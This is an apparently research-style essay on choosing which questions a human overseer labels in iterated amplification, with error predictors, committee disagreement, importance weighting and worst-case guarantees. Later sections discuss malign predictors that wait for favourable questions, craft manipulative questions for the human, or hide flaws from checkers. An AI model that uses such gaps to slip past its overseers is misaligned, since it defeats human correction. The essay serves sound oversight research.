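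However, the choice of labels may explain little of the improvement. The method also left doubtful GPT-4o labels out of the reward model's training data and repeated each human label several times to give it more weight. When Xu and colleagues switched off both steps, five rounds of selected human labels raised the reward model's accuracy on dialogues only from 75.0% to 75.8%. With both steps on, it reached 87.7%. The random baseline in the table only added human labels to GPT-4o's, so the comparison doesn't show how well randomly chosen labels would have done with the same two steps.

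This matters less for H', which trains only on the overseer's decisions. But a few hundred of the overseer's answers, mixed into X's training data with millions of answers from H' and X, would probably have almost no effect unless X trained on them many times.

The expert who settles doubtful cases can also be another model. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that strong language models judge unfamiliar answers better than ordinary reward models, but cost much more to run. A program can therefore call on the strong model only when the reward model is unsure. In amplification, a stronger model could calculate 84 × 19, but it could not supply a value judgment that has to come from the overseer.

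### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Who gave the labels | Number of labels | Selection compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, Leike and colleagues | A program | 700 or 5,500 per task | Better on some tasks, worse on others |
| Gleave and Irving | People | 4,096 comparisons | No significant difference |
| Lightman and colleagues | A model | Up to 200 solutions per problem | About 2.6 times as efficient |
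| Duan and colleagues | A model | About 50,000 solutions | F1 score 3.3 points higher |
| Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues | People | 6% or 7% of the data | Win rate 5.6 or 2.5 points higher, with other changes |
| Oh and colleagues | Models | 10,000 comparisons | No consistent difference |

The clearest gains came from judging steps in mathematics, where each step usually has a definite answer. The labelers in those comparisons were also models, which probably labeled more consistently than people would. Lightman and colleagues required people to agree with the researchers' own labels on at least 75% of a set of test questions before they could label most of the solutions. That is a low threshold for a task with right answers, so a comparison using human labels might well have found less than a 2.6-fold gain.

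For amplification, this suggests that selecting the human's questions will help more with steps like splitting a product than with steps like weighing cost against delay. Unfortunately, the overseer is needed most for the second kind.

The committee's diversity matters too, but the results don't show how much is enough. Duan and colleagues got a gain from very similar heads, and the dropout result shows that a poor approximation of a committee can be useless. Before relying on a committee, a designer can check whether H' is wrong more often where its members disagree, which takes only a few hundred random labels.

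A program can be more selective with a larger pool, taking the best of 1,000 candidates instead of the best of two. But the highest-scoring questions in a large pool may be near-duplicates. If H' splits 384 × 19 badly, it will probably also split 385 × 19 and 384 × 18 badly, and one label could correct all three. A program that sends all three to the overseer wastes two labels. Random choice rarely picks near-duplicates together.

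Random choice is also harder to beat in some settings than in others. Oh and colleagues point out that when the model being trained produces the pool, random pairs from it are already relevant and varied. The same is true in amplification, where the questions come from the current H' and X.

Random choice wastes more labels as the model improves. If a reward model is wrong on 38% of comparisons, about 380 of 1,000 random labels will correct it. If H', the model that predicts the human's answers, is right 98% of the time, only about 20 of 1,000 will. A rule that picked questions H' gets wrong 20% of the time would find 200. Selection should therefore help more late in training than early on, although nobody has tested this in amplification.

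### Why some labels must still be random

The error rate in a selected sample can be far from the model's overall rate. In the small first phase of Lightman and colleagues' data collection, labelers built up solutions one step at a time, continuing from steps they had marked as correct, and 85% of the labeled solutions ended in a correct answer. In the second phase, the program searched for convincing mistakes, and 13% of the labeled solutions did. Neither figure measures how often the model solved a problem. Because the selected data was so heavily skewed toward wrong answers, Lightman and colleagues drew a separate random set of 100 solutions per problem to train a comparison model that judged whole solutions.

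*Importance weights* correct this kind of bias. Each label counts in inverse proportion to the probability that the program would request it. If πᵢ is that probability for question i, and eᵢ is 1 when H' was wrong and 0 when it was right, the estimated error rate over N questions is

(1/N) × Σ eᵢ / πᵢ,

where the sum covers only the labeled questions.

Suppose H' makes 10,000 decisions in a day, and a committee flags 1,000 of them as doubtful. The overseer can label 500, and the program draws 400 at random from the flagged decisions and 100 from the rest:

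| Decisions by H' | Total | Actually wrong | Labeled | Errors found, on average | Weight of each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 300 | 400 | 120 | 2.5 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 90 | 100 | 1 | 90 |

The true error rate is 390 in 10,000, or 3.9%, but the overseer finds 121 errors in 500 labels, or 24%. With the weights, the 120 flagged errors count as 300 and the one unflagged error counts as 90, which gives the true rate of 3.9%.

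That is the average, and a single day's estimate can differ noticeably from it. The 100 unflagged labels have about a 37% chance of including no errors, which would lower the estimate to about 3.0%. If they include two errors, it rises to about 4.8%. The estimate is still about as precise as one from 500 labels drawn evenly from all 10,000 decisions, since both have a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. But the even draw would find only about 20 errors for H' to learn from, so the mixture is clearly better in this example.

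Weights work only if every decision has some chance of being labeled. If the program had spent all 500 labels on flagged decisions, no weight could have accounted for the 90 errors in the rest. Many selection rules give some decisions almost no chance. When a program takes the highest score out of 16 random candidates, as Gleave and Irving's did, it picks a question with a middling score about 2,000 times less often than random choice would. A label on such a question would need an enormous weight, so one error there would dominate the estimate. Setting aside a fixed share of the labels for random draws is much simpler.

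Those random labels are also the only ones likely to reveal errors that the committee never flags, which make up almost a quarter of all errors in the example. If the error rate on unflagged decisions began to rise, the overseer would learn that H' had become confidently wrong about something. To measure this rate accurately, the program has to record the decision H' made before H' trains on the overseer's response.

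The weights are needed to measure the error rate, but may not be needed for training. Weighted training would make each unflagged label count 36 times as much as a flagged one, which would undo most of the emphasis on hard cases. Lightman and colleagues found that their selected data improved the small reward models even though it contained far more wrong solutions than a random sample would.

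## Training a second model to predict where the first will fail

A program can measure low confidence and disagreement before anyone has found a mistake. Once the overseer has labeled some questions, the program can also use the record of the model's mistakes to train a second model to predict where the first will fail next. *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA* (Evan Hubinger, 2019) describes how to build such a model into iterated amplification. The idea came out of a conversation with Geoffrey Irving and Buck Shlegeris and borrows from *debate*, a training method in which one model looks for flaws in another's argument. Hubinger gives a procedure, mostly in notation, but no experimental results.

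### Following the worse branch

Hubinger calls the added model the adversary, but *error predictor* describes its job better. With the multiplication example, the procedure goes like this:

1. The overseer splits 384 × 19 into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19.
2. X answers both, say with 5,700 and 1,496.
3. The error predictor scores each answer. The score is the expected error with a minus sign, so a lower score is worse. Suppose 5,700 gets −0.2 and 1,496 gets −1.7.
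4. The program keeps X's answer to the subquestion with the better score. It hands the other one, 84 × 19, back to the overseer, who splits it as in step 1, and so on down to a question the overseer can answer without splitting.
5. The overseer combines 5,700 with the corrected 1,596 to get 7,296. If two subanswers aren't enough, the overseer can ask for another pair.

The program doesn't always pick the lower score. It first adds a random number to each score, drawn from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and then compares the totals. If the scores differ by d, the overseer gets the lower-scoring subquestion with probability

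1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ).

This probability is 82% for the difference of 1.5 in the example, and 50% when the scores are equal. Without the noise, the program would never check the subquestions that the error predictor wrongly rated as safe. If the scores all lay between −1 and 0, the probability could never exceed 73%, and a designer who wanted the error predictor to have more influence would have to widen their range.

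Hubinger compares the technique to importance sampling, but over ten levels the weights needed to estimate the overall error rate become unusable. If a path has an 18% chance of taking the better-scored branch at each split, about one path in 25 million reaches a leaf that requires taking that branch all ten times. A designer would still need some labels drawn purely at random.

### What each model trains on

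Once the overseer has worked out 84 × 19, the program has two answers, 1,496 from X and 1,596 from the path. The program trains X to give 1,596 and trains the error predictor to predict how far off X was. It also trains X to reproduce the overseer's splits and combinations, so in this proposal one model serves as both X and H'. The error predictor scores those decisions as well as the answers.

The training target is therefore the gap between the direct answer and the amplified one, which is misleading when the amplified answer is the wrong one. If the random numbers select 300 × 19 for the overseer instead, the overseer won't correct X's 1,496. A correct direct answer to 384 × 19 would then count as a mistake, and the error predictor would learn to expect errors where there were none.

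Hubinger's proposal also includes a separate distillation step, in which X splits a question, answers both subquestions, combines the answers, and trains on the result, with no human involved. A later stage adds a confidence threshold α. If the error predictor scores X's own answer, split or combination at α or above, the program uses it. Otherwise, the program asks the human.

I think the threshold is better for saving human effort than the choice of branch, which depends only on how well X answers each subquestion. An overseer who follows the branch from 84 × 19 down to 4 × 9 may only be confirming splits that the model already makes correctly. With the threshold, the answer scores determine where to split further, and the scores for splits and combinations determine whether a person has to do the splitting or combining.

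### Counting the saving

In the tree with ten levels below the root, one path contains 11 of the 2,047 nodes. It takes 31 responses (three for each node above the leaf and one for the leaf) instead of 4,093. At a minute per response, that is about half an hour instead of 68 hours.

This method visits fewer nodes because it follows one branch and lets X answer the rest. The error predictor only affects which branch is followed, so choosing the branch at random would also lead to 11 visited nodes. The 2018 system needs even fewer responses per question, because its overseer handles a single node and X answers both subquestions. With 31 responses, that system covers about ten questions drawn at random from D, so the responses chosen using the error predictor have to be more useful for training than those ten questions.

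Even if the scores are poor, a path has the advantage of giving one label at every level of the tree. The top steps therefore get as many labels as the leaves, much as they did in the book study when the program began by drawing a depth.

The count also depends on the overseer asking only one pair of subquestions per node. If the overseer asks two pairs at each node and follows one branch from each pair, the path becomes a tree of 2,047 nodes. That is a tiny share of the full tree, which then has about 1.4 million nodes, but far too much work for one question.

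Hubinger suggests also using the error predictor to check a finished answer. Finding a mistake in a tree of n nodes may require reading all n, but with a perfect error predictor it would take about log n steps. The search succeeds only if the predictor picks the faulty branch at every level. A predictor that is right 99% of the time at each level would find a mistake ten levels down in 90% of cases. At 90% accuracy per level, that falls to 35% of cases, and at 70% to 3%.

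### Shah's variant

Always following one branch is wasteful when X has answered both subquestions correctly, and it isn't enough when both answers are wrong. If X returned 5,600 for 300 × 19 as well as 1,496 for 84 × 19, correcting only one of them would leave the final product wrong.

In a comment on the proposal, Rohin Shah suggested deciding separately for each subquestion whether to expand it. The program would turn each score into a probability, with lower scores giving higher probabilities, and expand the subquestion with that probability. Neither, one or both subquestions may therefore go back to the overseer. Shah thought this could replace the separate distillation and threshold stages with a single procedure.

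The number of nodes the overseer visits is very sensitive to the probability. Suppose every subquestion has the same probability p of expansion, and each expanded node has two subquestions. An average of 2p nodes are then expanded on the level below the root, (2p)² on the next, and so on, so the expected total over ten levels is

1 + 2p + (2p)² + … + (2p)¹⁰.

| Probability p | Expected nodes, ten levels | Expected nodes, twenty levels |
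|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 21 |
| 0.6 | 32 | 225 |
| 1 | 2,047 | 2,097,151 |

Below p = 0.5, the total stays bounded however deep the tree is. At p = 0.4, for example, it never exceeds 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5. Above p = 0.5, the total grows exponentially with depth. This threshold is one divided by the number of subquestions, so a step with 12 subanswers, like those in the book study, would need p below about 8% to keep the total bounded.

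At p = 0.5, the average is 11 nodes, as in Hubinger's version, but a quarter of top-level questions stop at the root because neither subquestion is expanded, while others take far more than 11 nodes. This is an improvement if the scores are accurate, because the extra nodes go to questions where X is weak. As X improves, its scores rise and the probabilities fall, so the human's workload shrinks without manual adjustment.

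Hubinger agreed that the stages could be merged but defended the distillation step, because it trains X further without more calls to the human. Shah answered that the new procedure also allows this, since the program expands nothing when both scores are good. I think Hubinger's argument is stronger. In Shah's version, the overseer still splits the top question and combines the subanswers, so every question requires at least three responses. In 2018, X trained on roughly 32 million distinct question-answer pairs. If an overseer had to handle each of those questions, the total could approach 100 million responses. To avoid that, the program must also let X do the splitting and combining when its scores are high, as the threshold does.

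### Whether a model can learn to predict errors

The best evidence that this kind of prediction can beat random choice comes from image recognition. Yoo and Kweon (2019), in *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, attached a small module to a network and trained it to predict the network's loss on each image. They started with labels for 1,000 random images. In each round they added labels for the 1,000 images with the highest predicted loss, then retrained both the network and the module.

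| Task | Random choice | Entropy | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the main object in a picture | 87.6% | 90.6% | 91.0% |
| Drawing boxes around objects | 71.2% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Locating parts of the body | 78.6% | 79.0% | 80.5% |

The figures are each task's standard score at the end of labeling. Predicted loss did best on every task, though it beat entropy only slightly on the task where entropy already worked well. It helped more on tasks where the network's output has no natural measure of confidence. Writing a transit plan in free text is probably more like those tasks than like naming an object.

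Yoo and Kweon's module learned only to rank images by the network's loss on them. They first trained it to predict the loss itself. This failed because the network's losses fall throughout training, and the module mostly learned to follow that decline instead of telling hard images from easy ones. They then trained it on pairs of images, penalizing it when it put them in the wrong order. By the end, it ordered about 91% of pairs correctly when the task was naming objects, and 70% to 75% in the other two tasks.

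The 2019 proposal trains the error predictor on the difference between its prediction and the actual loss, as in the version that failed. Choosing between two subquestions needs only a ranking, so training on pairs would be enough for that. But the threshold α needs a score whose meaning stays the same over time, which a ranking doesn't provide, so a designer would have to recalibrate the threshold regularly against labels for randomly chosen questions. Ranking two subquestions from the same split may also be harder than ranking two random images, because the subquestions tend to resemble each other.

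#### Predicted error and committee disagreement

An error predictor can reveal mistakes that a committee misses because all its members make them. It learns from the overseer's labels of past mistakes, so it doesn't need the models to disagree. For example, if every version of H' answers incorrectly and with high confidence that passengers on night buses would accept a longer walk, an error predictor trained on those labels can flag the next such question.

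Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, make this argument in general terms. They define epistemic uncertainty as a model's expected error minus the error that even the best possible model would make, and estimate it as

u(q) = e(q) − a(q),

where e is the error predictor's output for question q and a is an estimate of the aleatoric part. Hubinger's scores leave out a. Suppose the predicted error is 0.30 on a question about tram routes and 0.12 on one about fares, and the overseer's own inconsistency accounts for 0.28 of the first and 0.02 of the second. By raw predicted error, the tram question should go to the human. After the subtraction it scores 0.02 and the fares question 0.10, so the label should go to the fares question. Repeated labels on the same question can give an estimate of a, provided the overseer doesn't just repeat the last answer from memory.

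The error predictor also has to learn from mistakes on questions the model hadn't yet trained on. A model usually does well on its own training examples, so an error predictor trained on those would predict too few errors. Lahlou and colleagues solve this without setting any labels aside. When a new label arrives, the program first records how wrong the current model was, then trains the model on that label.

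These records go out of date. If H' once asked for 84 × 9 instead of 84 × 19 and a label has since corrected it, the old record still marks that question as one where H' fails. Lahlou and colleagues therefore give the error predictor extra inputs that change during training, such as how close the question is to the existing training data and how much a committee disagrees about it. In their experiments, the question alone wasn't enough. A designer can therefore combine the two methods by using committee variance as an input to the error predictor. The experiments covered tasks such as searching for the highest point of an unknown function and predicting the effects of drug combinations. None involved a person answering questions in amplification.

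Disagreement still has the clear advantage of needing no examples of mistakes. Late in training, labels for randomly chosen questions reveal so few of the first model's mistakes that an error predictor has little to learn from.

### Objections to relying on a second model

At the start of training, the error predictor's scores are close to meaningless. This does little damage when the scores are used to choose a branch, because the choice just becomes random. It is more serious when the scores are compared with the threshold, because a wrongly high score keeps a question away from the human. Hubinger answered that keeping the stages separate avoids the problem, because the error predictor should be good enough by the time the threshold is used. If the threshold applied from the beginning, as in a merged procedure, he would want to change it gradually during training. Shah thought that could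 also make sense.

Lahlou and colleagues offer a way to shorten the period when the second model predicts poorly. Suppose the overseer has labeled 1,000 randomly chosen questions. The program can train a version of H' on 900 of them and record its errors on the other 100. Doing this ten times, with a different 100 left out each time, takes extra computation but yields 1,000 records of how H' performs on questions it wasn't trained on.

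One model may also become much stronger than the other. An error predictor that is far weaker than X can't tell a subtle mistake from a correct answer, so its scores stop being useful just as X's answers become too hard for people to check. Hubinger suggests letting each model call the other. To score 1,496 as an answer to 84 × 19, for example, the error predictor could ask X for 84 × 20, subtract 84 from 1,680, and get 1,596 instead. This works only if X is reliable on the question that the error predictor asks.

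The two models might also fail on the same questions, in which case the program would never send the human the questions that X gets wrong. Hubinger leaves this as an open problem.

### Later work on finding the faulty step

No published experiment appears to have tested the 2019 proposal. The closest follow-up is Hubinger's own *Synthesizing amplification and debate* (2020), which combines the two training methods. In that design, some random procedure determines whether each call to the human is worth making, and a footnote gives the 2019 scheme as one such procedure.

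The closest recent related work, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), is theoretical and starts from a difficulty that would also defeat an error predictor. Suppose a model answers that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The model divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and answers for each range that it contains no factor. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so one of those ten answers must be false, but nobody knows an efficient way to find out which. An error predictor could identify the top answer as wrong with certainty and still have only a one in ten chance of sending the human to the right range.

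In their protocol, one model, the *prover*, splits a claim into subclaims, and another, the *estimator*, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that its probability is too high or too low. In the prime example, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a probability of 0.9. If the prover picks one at random and bets that 0.9 is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages zero. The prover therefore can't profit from an argument whose flaw neither model can locate. The estimator's probabilities one level down settle each bet, except in the last round, where a human judgment settles it.

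Like the 2019 scheme, this method follows a single path guided by numbers from a second model. But here the model under examination chooses the branch, and the human's judgment at the end serves as a reward. Hubinger's overseer instead splits questions and combines answers at every level, producing labels for the model to imitate. The protection against hidden flaws also has a drawback. An estimator can defeat a correct argument by giving many of its subclaims slightly low probabilities, so an honest prover needs an argument that still holds when those probabilities change slightly. A conclusion supported by most of a large group of studies can meet this requirement, but a long calculation in which every step must be right is much less robust. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove their results and report no training runs.

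Other researchers train models to find mistakes in long records of an AI agent's actions rather than in trees of questions. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that even the strongest general-purpose models found the first mistake in only a minority of long records. This is a good reason to train a specialized model rather than simply ask X to review its own tree. The paper's specialized model, Scout, is small and was trained on software and computer-use tasks in which every step was already labeled correct or incorrect.

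Scout also had almost nothing to learn from when it was rewarded only for labeling every step correctly, and a designer could easily repeat this problem. A model that labels 90% of steps correctly, with independent errors, gets all 50 steps of a record right about once in 200 attempts. The 2019 error predictor avoids this because it gets a separate target for each question on the path.

Annotated mistakes also let researchers test an error predictor before relying on it. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides solutions with marked errors for research on oversight, and cites an earlier study in which model-written critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries. Researchers can use such data to check whether an error predictor points to the right step, but not whether a label on that step improves H' on other questions.

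The toy tasks from 2018 would allow a direct test, since an experimenter can consult their hand-written overseer freely and a program can compute every correct answer. The experimenter could give three versions of the system the same number of overseer responses and choose the branch at random in the first, by committee in the second and with an error predictor in the third. If the error predictor didn't clearly beat random choice there, with unlimited correct answers to learn from, it would be unlikely to do so when the overseer is a person.

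## How few human answers can be guaranteed to suffice

A selection rule that does well on toy tasks may fail elsewhere, perhaps on the kind of question where mistakes matter most. A guarantee has to hold for every pattern of mistakes the model could make. Christiano posed finding such a guarantee as an open problem and summarized it in *Active learning for opaque predictors*. Researchers have since proved results about easier versions of the problem.

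### One answer a day

In Christiano's problem, a system answers 100,000 questions a day by predicting what a human would say. The human has time to answer only one of them each day. A day is bad if even one of the predictions is unacceptable. The aim is to choose which questions the human answers so that there are as few bad days as possible.

Christiano measures errors by *log loss*. If the predictor gave the human's actual answer a probability of p, its loss is −log₂ p, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and 2 bits for p = 0.25. He assumes that some good predictor exists whose predictions are always acceptable, although nobody has to know which one it is. Two more assumptions connect the system's predictor to the good one:

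- If the predictor's expected loss over a whole day is less than 1 bit above the good predictor's, its predictions that day are acceptable too.
- Over any sequence of training questions, its total loss is at most R bits above the good predictor's. Christiano uses R = 10 as an example.

So on a bad day, the predictor's expected loss over all N = 100,000 questions is at least 1 bit too high. A randomly chosen question reveals on average only 1/100,000 of a bit of this excess, so using up the ten bits could take N × R = 1,000,000 bad days, or more than 2,700 years. Christiano doubts that any rule can guarantee fewer than about 1,000 bad days, but he would be happy with any limit that doesn't grow with N.

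He assumes the questions come from the same distribution every day. He also wants the guarantee to hold when errors are adversarial, meaning they fall where they do the most harm.

### Ruling out candidates

The problem is much easier if the predictor works from a known list of candidate models of the human, one of which is right. The program asks the human only when the remaining candidates disagree, and then drops every candidate whose answer differs from the human's. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) point out in *Knows What It Knows* that n candidates never require more than n − 1 answers, because each answer rules out at least one.

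With eight candidates, that is seven answers, but three can be enough. Suppose the candidates differ on whether fewer delays justify a higher cost, whether faster trips justify longer walks, and whether night service justifies the noise. If each candidate is one of the eight combinations of yes and no, a question on each issue halves the list, from eight to four to two to one.

Now suppose that the seven wrong candidates copy the right one except on one odd question each. One is wrong only about night buses, another only about ferries, and so on. Every question now splits the list seven to one, and if the human sides with the majority, only one candidate drops out. The saving from halving disappears:

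| Candidates | Answers needed if every question splits them evenly | Most answers needed if each wrong candidate errs on its own question |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 7 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1,023 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 1,048,575 |

The middle row explains Christiano's figure of about 1,000. A predictor that starts with equal weight on 1,024 candidates can lose at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits more than the right candidate, so R is 10. If each wrong candidate gets just one question wrong, and no two get the same one wrong, the predictor has a 1 in 1,024 chance of error on each of 1,023 questions, and about a 63% chance of at least one error that day. Ruling out a candidate leaves one fewer question the predictor could get wrong but slightly raises the chance of error on each of the others, so the daily risk stays near 63% until only a few candidates are left.

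Choosing the questions still helps greatly in this case. If the same 100,000 questions came up every day, a program that asked the human about one new odd question a day would get through all the odd ones in 1,023 days. Random choice would take about 750,000 days on average.

Christiano notes that the list can contain several good candidates instead of a single right one. If the good candidates together hold at least a thousandth of the total weight, asking about the most disputed question each day limits the bad days to 1,000.

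### When there is only one model

Training a neural network normally produces one model, not a weighted list of candidates. A committee of models can replace the list, but nothing guarantees that any member is right.

Christiano gives an example of what a program might miss. Suppose a predictor gives a 50% probability to the ordinary explanation of its observations and 50% to the hypothesis that they come from a simulation that someone else controls. The two could make the same predictions except on a few strategically chosen questions. One human answer to any of those would rule out the simulation hypothesis. But if only one of the 100,000 questions is of this kind, random choice would take about 270 years on average to find it.

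A program that could see both hypotheses would simply look for a question on which they disagree. From the outside, it sees only that the predictor splits its probability evenly on that question. That could also be aleatoric uncertainty, as when the overseer has no preference between two good ways to split 384 × 19:

| Question | Predictor's loss | Good predictor's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simulation hypothesis predicts a different answer | 1 bit | About 0 | About 1 bit |
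| The human is equally likely to choose either split | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

The gap determines how much a human answer teaches the predictor, and nobody can calculate it without the good predictor.

Christiano considered using the predictor to propose questions that it will answer badly. If it answers them badly, training makes rapid progress. If it answers them well but would have failed on another question, it has at least learned that it is poor at predicting its own failures. That progress may be exponentially slower, which is why he hoped for a limit of 2ᴿ. The idea still requires a way to recognize a bad answer, and the loss alone doesn't provide one. Christiano found that none of the standard active learning measures seemed to work in the worst case. A separately trained error predictor has the same problem, because its training data contain no examples of mistakes that haven't come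 up yet.

### When the questions form a tree

Christiano was especially interested in a version where the questions form a tree. His example question is how many primes have 100 binary digits. A person could split this into how many start with 10 and how many start with 11, then split each of those by the next digit. One question for every string of up to 100 digits makes 2¹⁰¹ − 1 questions, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰.

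Suppose the predictor's count of 100-bit primes that start with 100100 is ten times too large. About 1 in 32 100-bit primes start that way, so adding up the counts would make the total about 28% too high. If the predictor can predict this wrong answer, the error also affects its direct answer to the top question, even if nobody asks the subquestion.

For this reason, Christiano counts a day as bad if the predictor would fail on any question in the tree, including those that never come up. A limit that grows with N is then useless, since N × R is about 2.5 × 10³¹ days. A program also can't check every question for disagreement, even with a known list of candidates, because one pass through the tree at a billion questions per second would take about 80 trillion years.

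With known candidates, a program can sometimes avoid the full search. Suppose two candidates give different totals for the top question, and each total follows from that candidate's own subanswers. The program can move down to a subquestion on which they differ and repeat. After at most 100 moves, it reaches either a leaf or a question where the candidates agree on the subanswers but not on how the human would combine them. The human's answer to that question rules out at least one candidate. But this search misses errors that cancel out or don't change the top answer, and Christiano's definition counts those errors too.

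### Who decides what the human sees

Looking for disagreement carries another risk if a candidate's errors are deliberate. In *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, Jessica Taylor considers a group of predictors in which one is good and the rest may be arbitrarily bad. A bad predictor could disagree with the good one on a strange question so that the program sends that question to the human. Asking the human that question might itself do harm, for example if its text were designed to manipulate the reader.

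Taylor's remedy is to ask the human only questions that arise naturally. The program takes questions in order and answers each one before the next arrives. If the predictors with good records disagree significantly, it asks the human, uses the human's answer, and updates the predictors' scores. Otherwise it gives the answer they agree on. A bad predictor may give good answers until a question that suits it arises, but it can't create that question. Taylor hoped to prove that the number of human answers need not grow much faster than the number of predictors.

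The program may therefore have to stop and wait for a human at a bad moment. Taylor's partial solution is to predict which questions will come up and ask the human the disputed ones in advance. The search for these questions must be weak, without looking inside the predictors or going through a huge number of possible questions, because a powerful search could again find a question effectively determined by a bad predictor.

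Both safeguards are harder to apply in amplification. Finding a rare error among 10³⁰ questions seems to require the kind of powerful search that Taylor wants to avoid. H' also writes most of the questions in a tree, as subquestions, so a bad predictor in that role could write the strange question itself. A designer could reduce this risk by showing the overseer only subquestions from splits that several predictors agree on, but would then never ask about some of the disputed ones.

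### Learning that knows what it knows

Taylor's scheme resembles what Li and colleagues call *KWIK* learning, for "knows what it knows". For each question, the learner must either give an accurate answer or say "I don't know" and see the correct one. A single inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of failure must stay below a chosen level, δ. The number of times the learner says "I don't know" must also stay below a limit fixed in advance, even if an opponent chooses the questions.

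This fits a setting where one bad answer can spoil a day. It also shows that the limit on human answers need not grow with the number of questions. Li and colleagues imagine a bar where one regular starts a fight on every visit unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. With ten regulars, there are 1,024 possible groups of guests but only 90 ways to assign the two roles. By eliminating wrong assignments, a learner can predict fights for every group after at most 89 answers.

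Requiring a learner never to be wrong can greatly increase the number of questions it must ask. Suppose an overseer approves a route only if it meets every condition on an unknown list drawn from 40 possible conditions. A learner that may make mistakes can answer "no" whenever it is unsure, and it will learn the list after at most 41 mistakes. A KWIK learner, which must never be wrong, may have to ask on the order of 2²⁰ times, or about a million.

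Inconsistent answers add to the cost. Suppose the human says "yes" to the same question with some fixed probability. To estimate that probability to within ε, with a chance of failure of at most δ, the learner needs up to

(1 / 2ε²) × ln(2/δ)

answers. With ε and δ both at 0.05, that is 738 answers to a single question.

KWIK also assumes that one of the learner's candidates is exactly right, but no model of a real person is likely to be. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, call this assumption a major limitation and study a version of KWIK that relaxes it.

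### A guarantee for imitating a person

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proved a guarantee for people who don't always give the same answer. The program has a weighted list of models of the person, which may be infinite but must include the true one. For each decision, it uses only the models with the most support so far. It gives each possible answer the lowest probability that any of those models gives it, and the remaining probability is the chance that it asks the person.

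For example, if one model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, and another gives 0.7 and 0.3, the program answers "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" with probability 0.1. It refers the question to the person with the remaining probability of 0.2, which would be zero if the models agreed exactly.

If θ is the probability of asking at each decision, Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of θ³ over all decisions, however many there are, is at most

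(k / α³) × (24/w + 12).

Here k is the number of possible answers, w is the weight the true model starts with, and α determines how many models the program considers. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the program never stops considering the true model, so α has to be much smaller than w.

These limits are very loose. With two possible answers, eight equally weighted models and α = 1/80, the true model stays in with a probability of at least 90%, but the limit on the sum is about 209 million. The program could therefore ask at each of the first 209 million or so decisions without exceeding the limit. Over a trillion decisions, the formula implies that it asks at most about 6% of the time. Halving both w and α makes the limit about 16 times larger. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence a weakness and don't know whether it can be improved.

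Their simulation did much better than the formula guarantees. A travel agent chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, and the program learns to imitate the agent from 531,441 possible models. In 20 runs of 32,768 time steps each, with about 12,300 client requests per run, the program queried the agent an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit.

They also prove that events the person would almost never cause remain unlikely when the program takes over. This guarantee is closer to what a designer wants than a low average error rate, but it weakens as the number of decisions grows.

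#### How many candidates are dangerous

In the discussion of Michael Cohen's 2021 post announcing the result, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano explained why a program can't ignore a lone dissenter. Suppose there are eight candidates and eight decisions. On one decision, all seven bad candidates propose the same catastrophic answer, and only the right one dissents. On each of the others, a single bad candidate dissents from the correct answer. All eight decisions look the same to the program, with seven candidates against one, so it has to keep asking the human.

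Vanessa Kosoy replied with a sketch that needs far fewer answers if only a few candidates are malign (would cause harm on purpose). She assumes that malign candidates have a total weight of at most ε and the right one has at least δ. For a yes-or-no question, the program gives the answer with more weight if its lead is greater than ε, which the malign candidates can't produce alone, or if no remaining candidate supports the other answer. Otherwise it asks the human.

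When the program does ask, the two sides have nearly equal weight, so the reply removes about half of the total. This can happen only about log₂(1/ε) times before the remaining weight is close to ε. After that, each reply removes at least one candidate with a weight of at least δ, so the total is roughly

log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ.

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, about 17 answers suffice, compared with up to 999 for ruling out a thousand equally weighted candidates one by one. If nearly all the weight could be malign, ε/δ is close to 1,000 and this reduction in answers disappears.

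Christiano agreed that this settles the number of questions for a program that keeps explicit candidates and a human who always answers the same way. But the guarantee depends on ε/δ, which nobody knows how to measure, and he thought it might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Under the usual way of assigning weights, each extra bit needed to describe a model halves its weight, so the ratio would be 2¹⁰⁰ if the right model took 100 bits more to describe than a malign one. Cohen expected the malign model to take more bits, because it has to compute both the right answer and when to depart from it. Christiano replied that part of a program isn't always simpler to describe than the whole, since a short program might generate the longer one that computes the answer.

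### Asking about unfamiliar situations

Other work replaces the list of candidates with a measure of how similar two situations are. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a program that can ask a mentor what to do at any step. The goal is for the program to be almost as likely as the mentor to get through T steps without a catastrophe, while asking on a shrinking share of the steps. They assume that if the program is in situation x and copies what the mentor did in situation x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most L × the distance between x and x′.

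They first prove that this isn't enough. The proof divides the range of situations into many small sections, each with its own right action, so that asking the mentor about one gives no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the program faces a million random situations but asks only 1,000 times. It has to guess in at least nine tenths of the sections. Each wrong guess adds only about 1 in 40,000 to the risk on average, but the program makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

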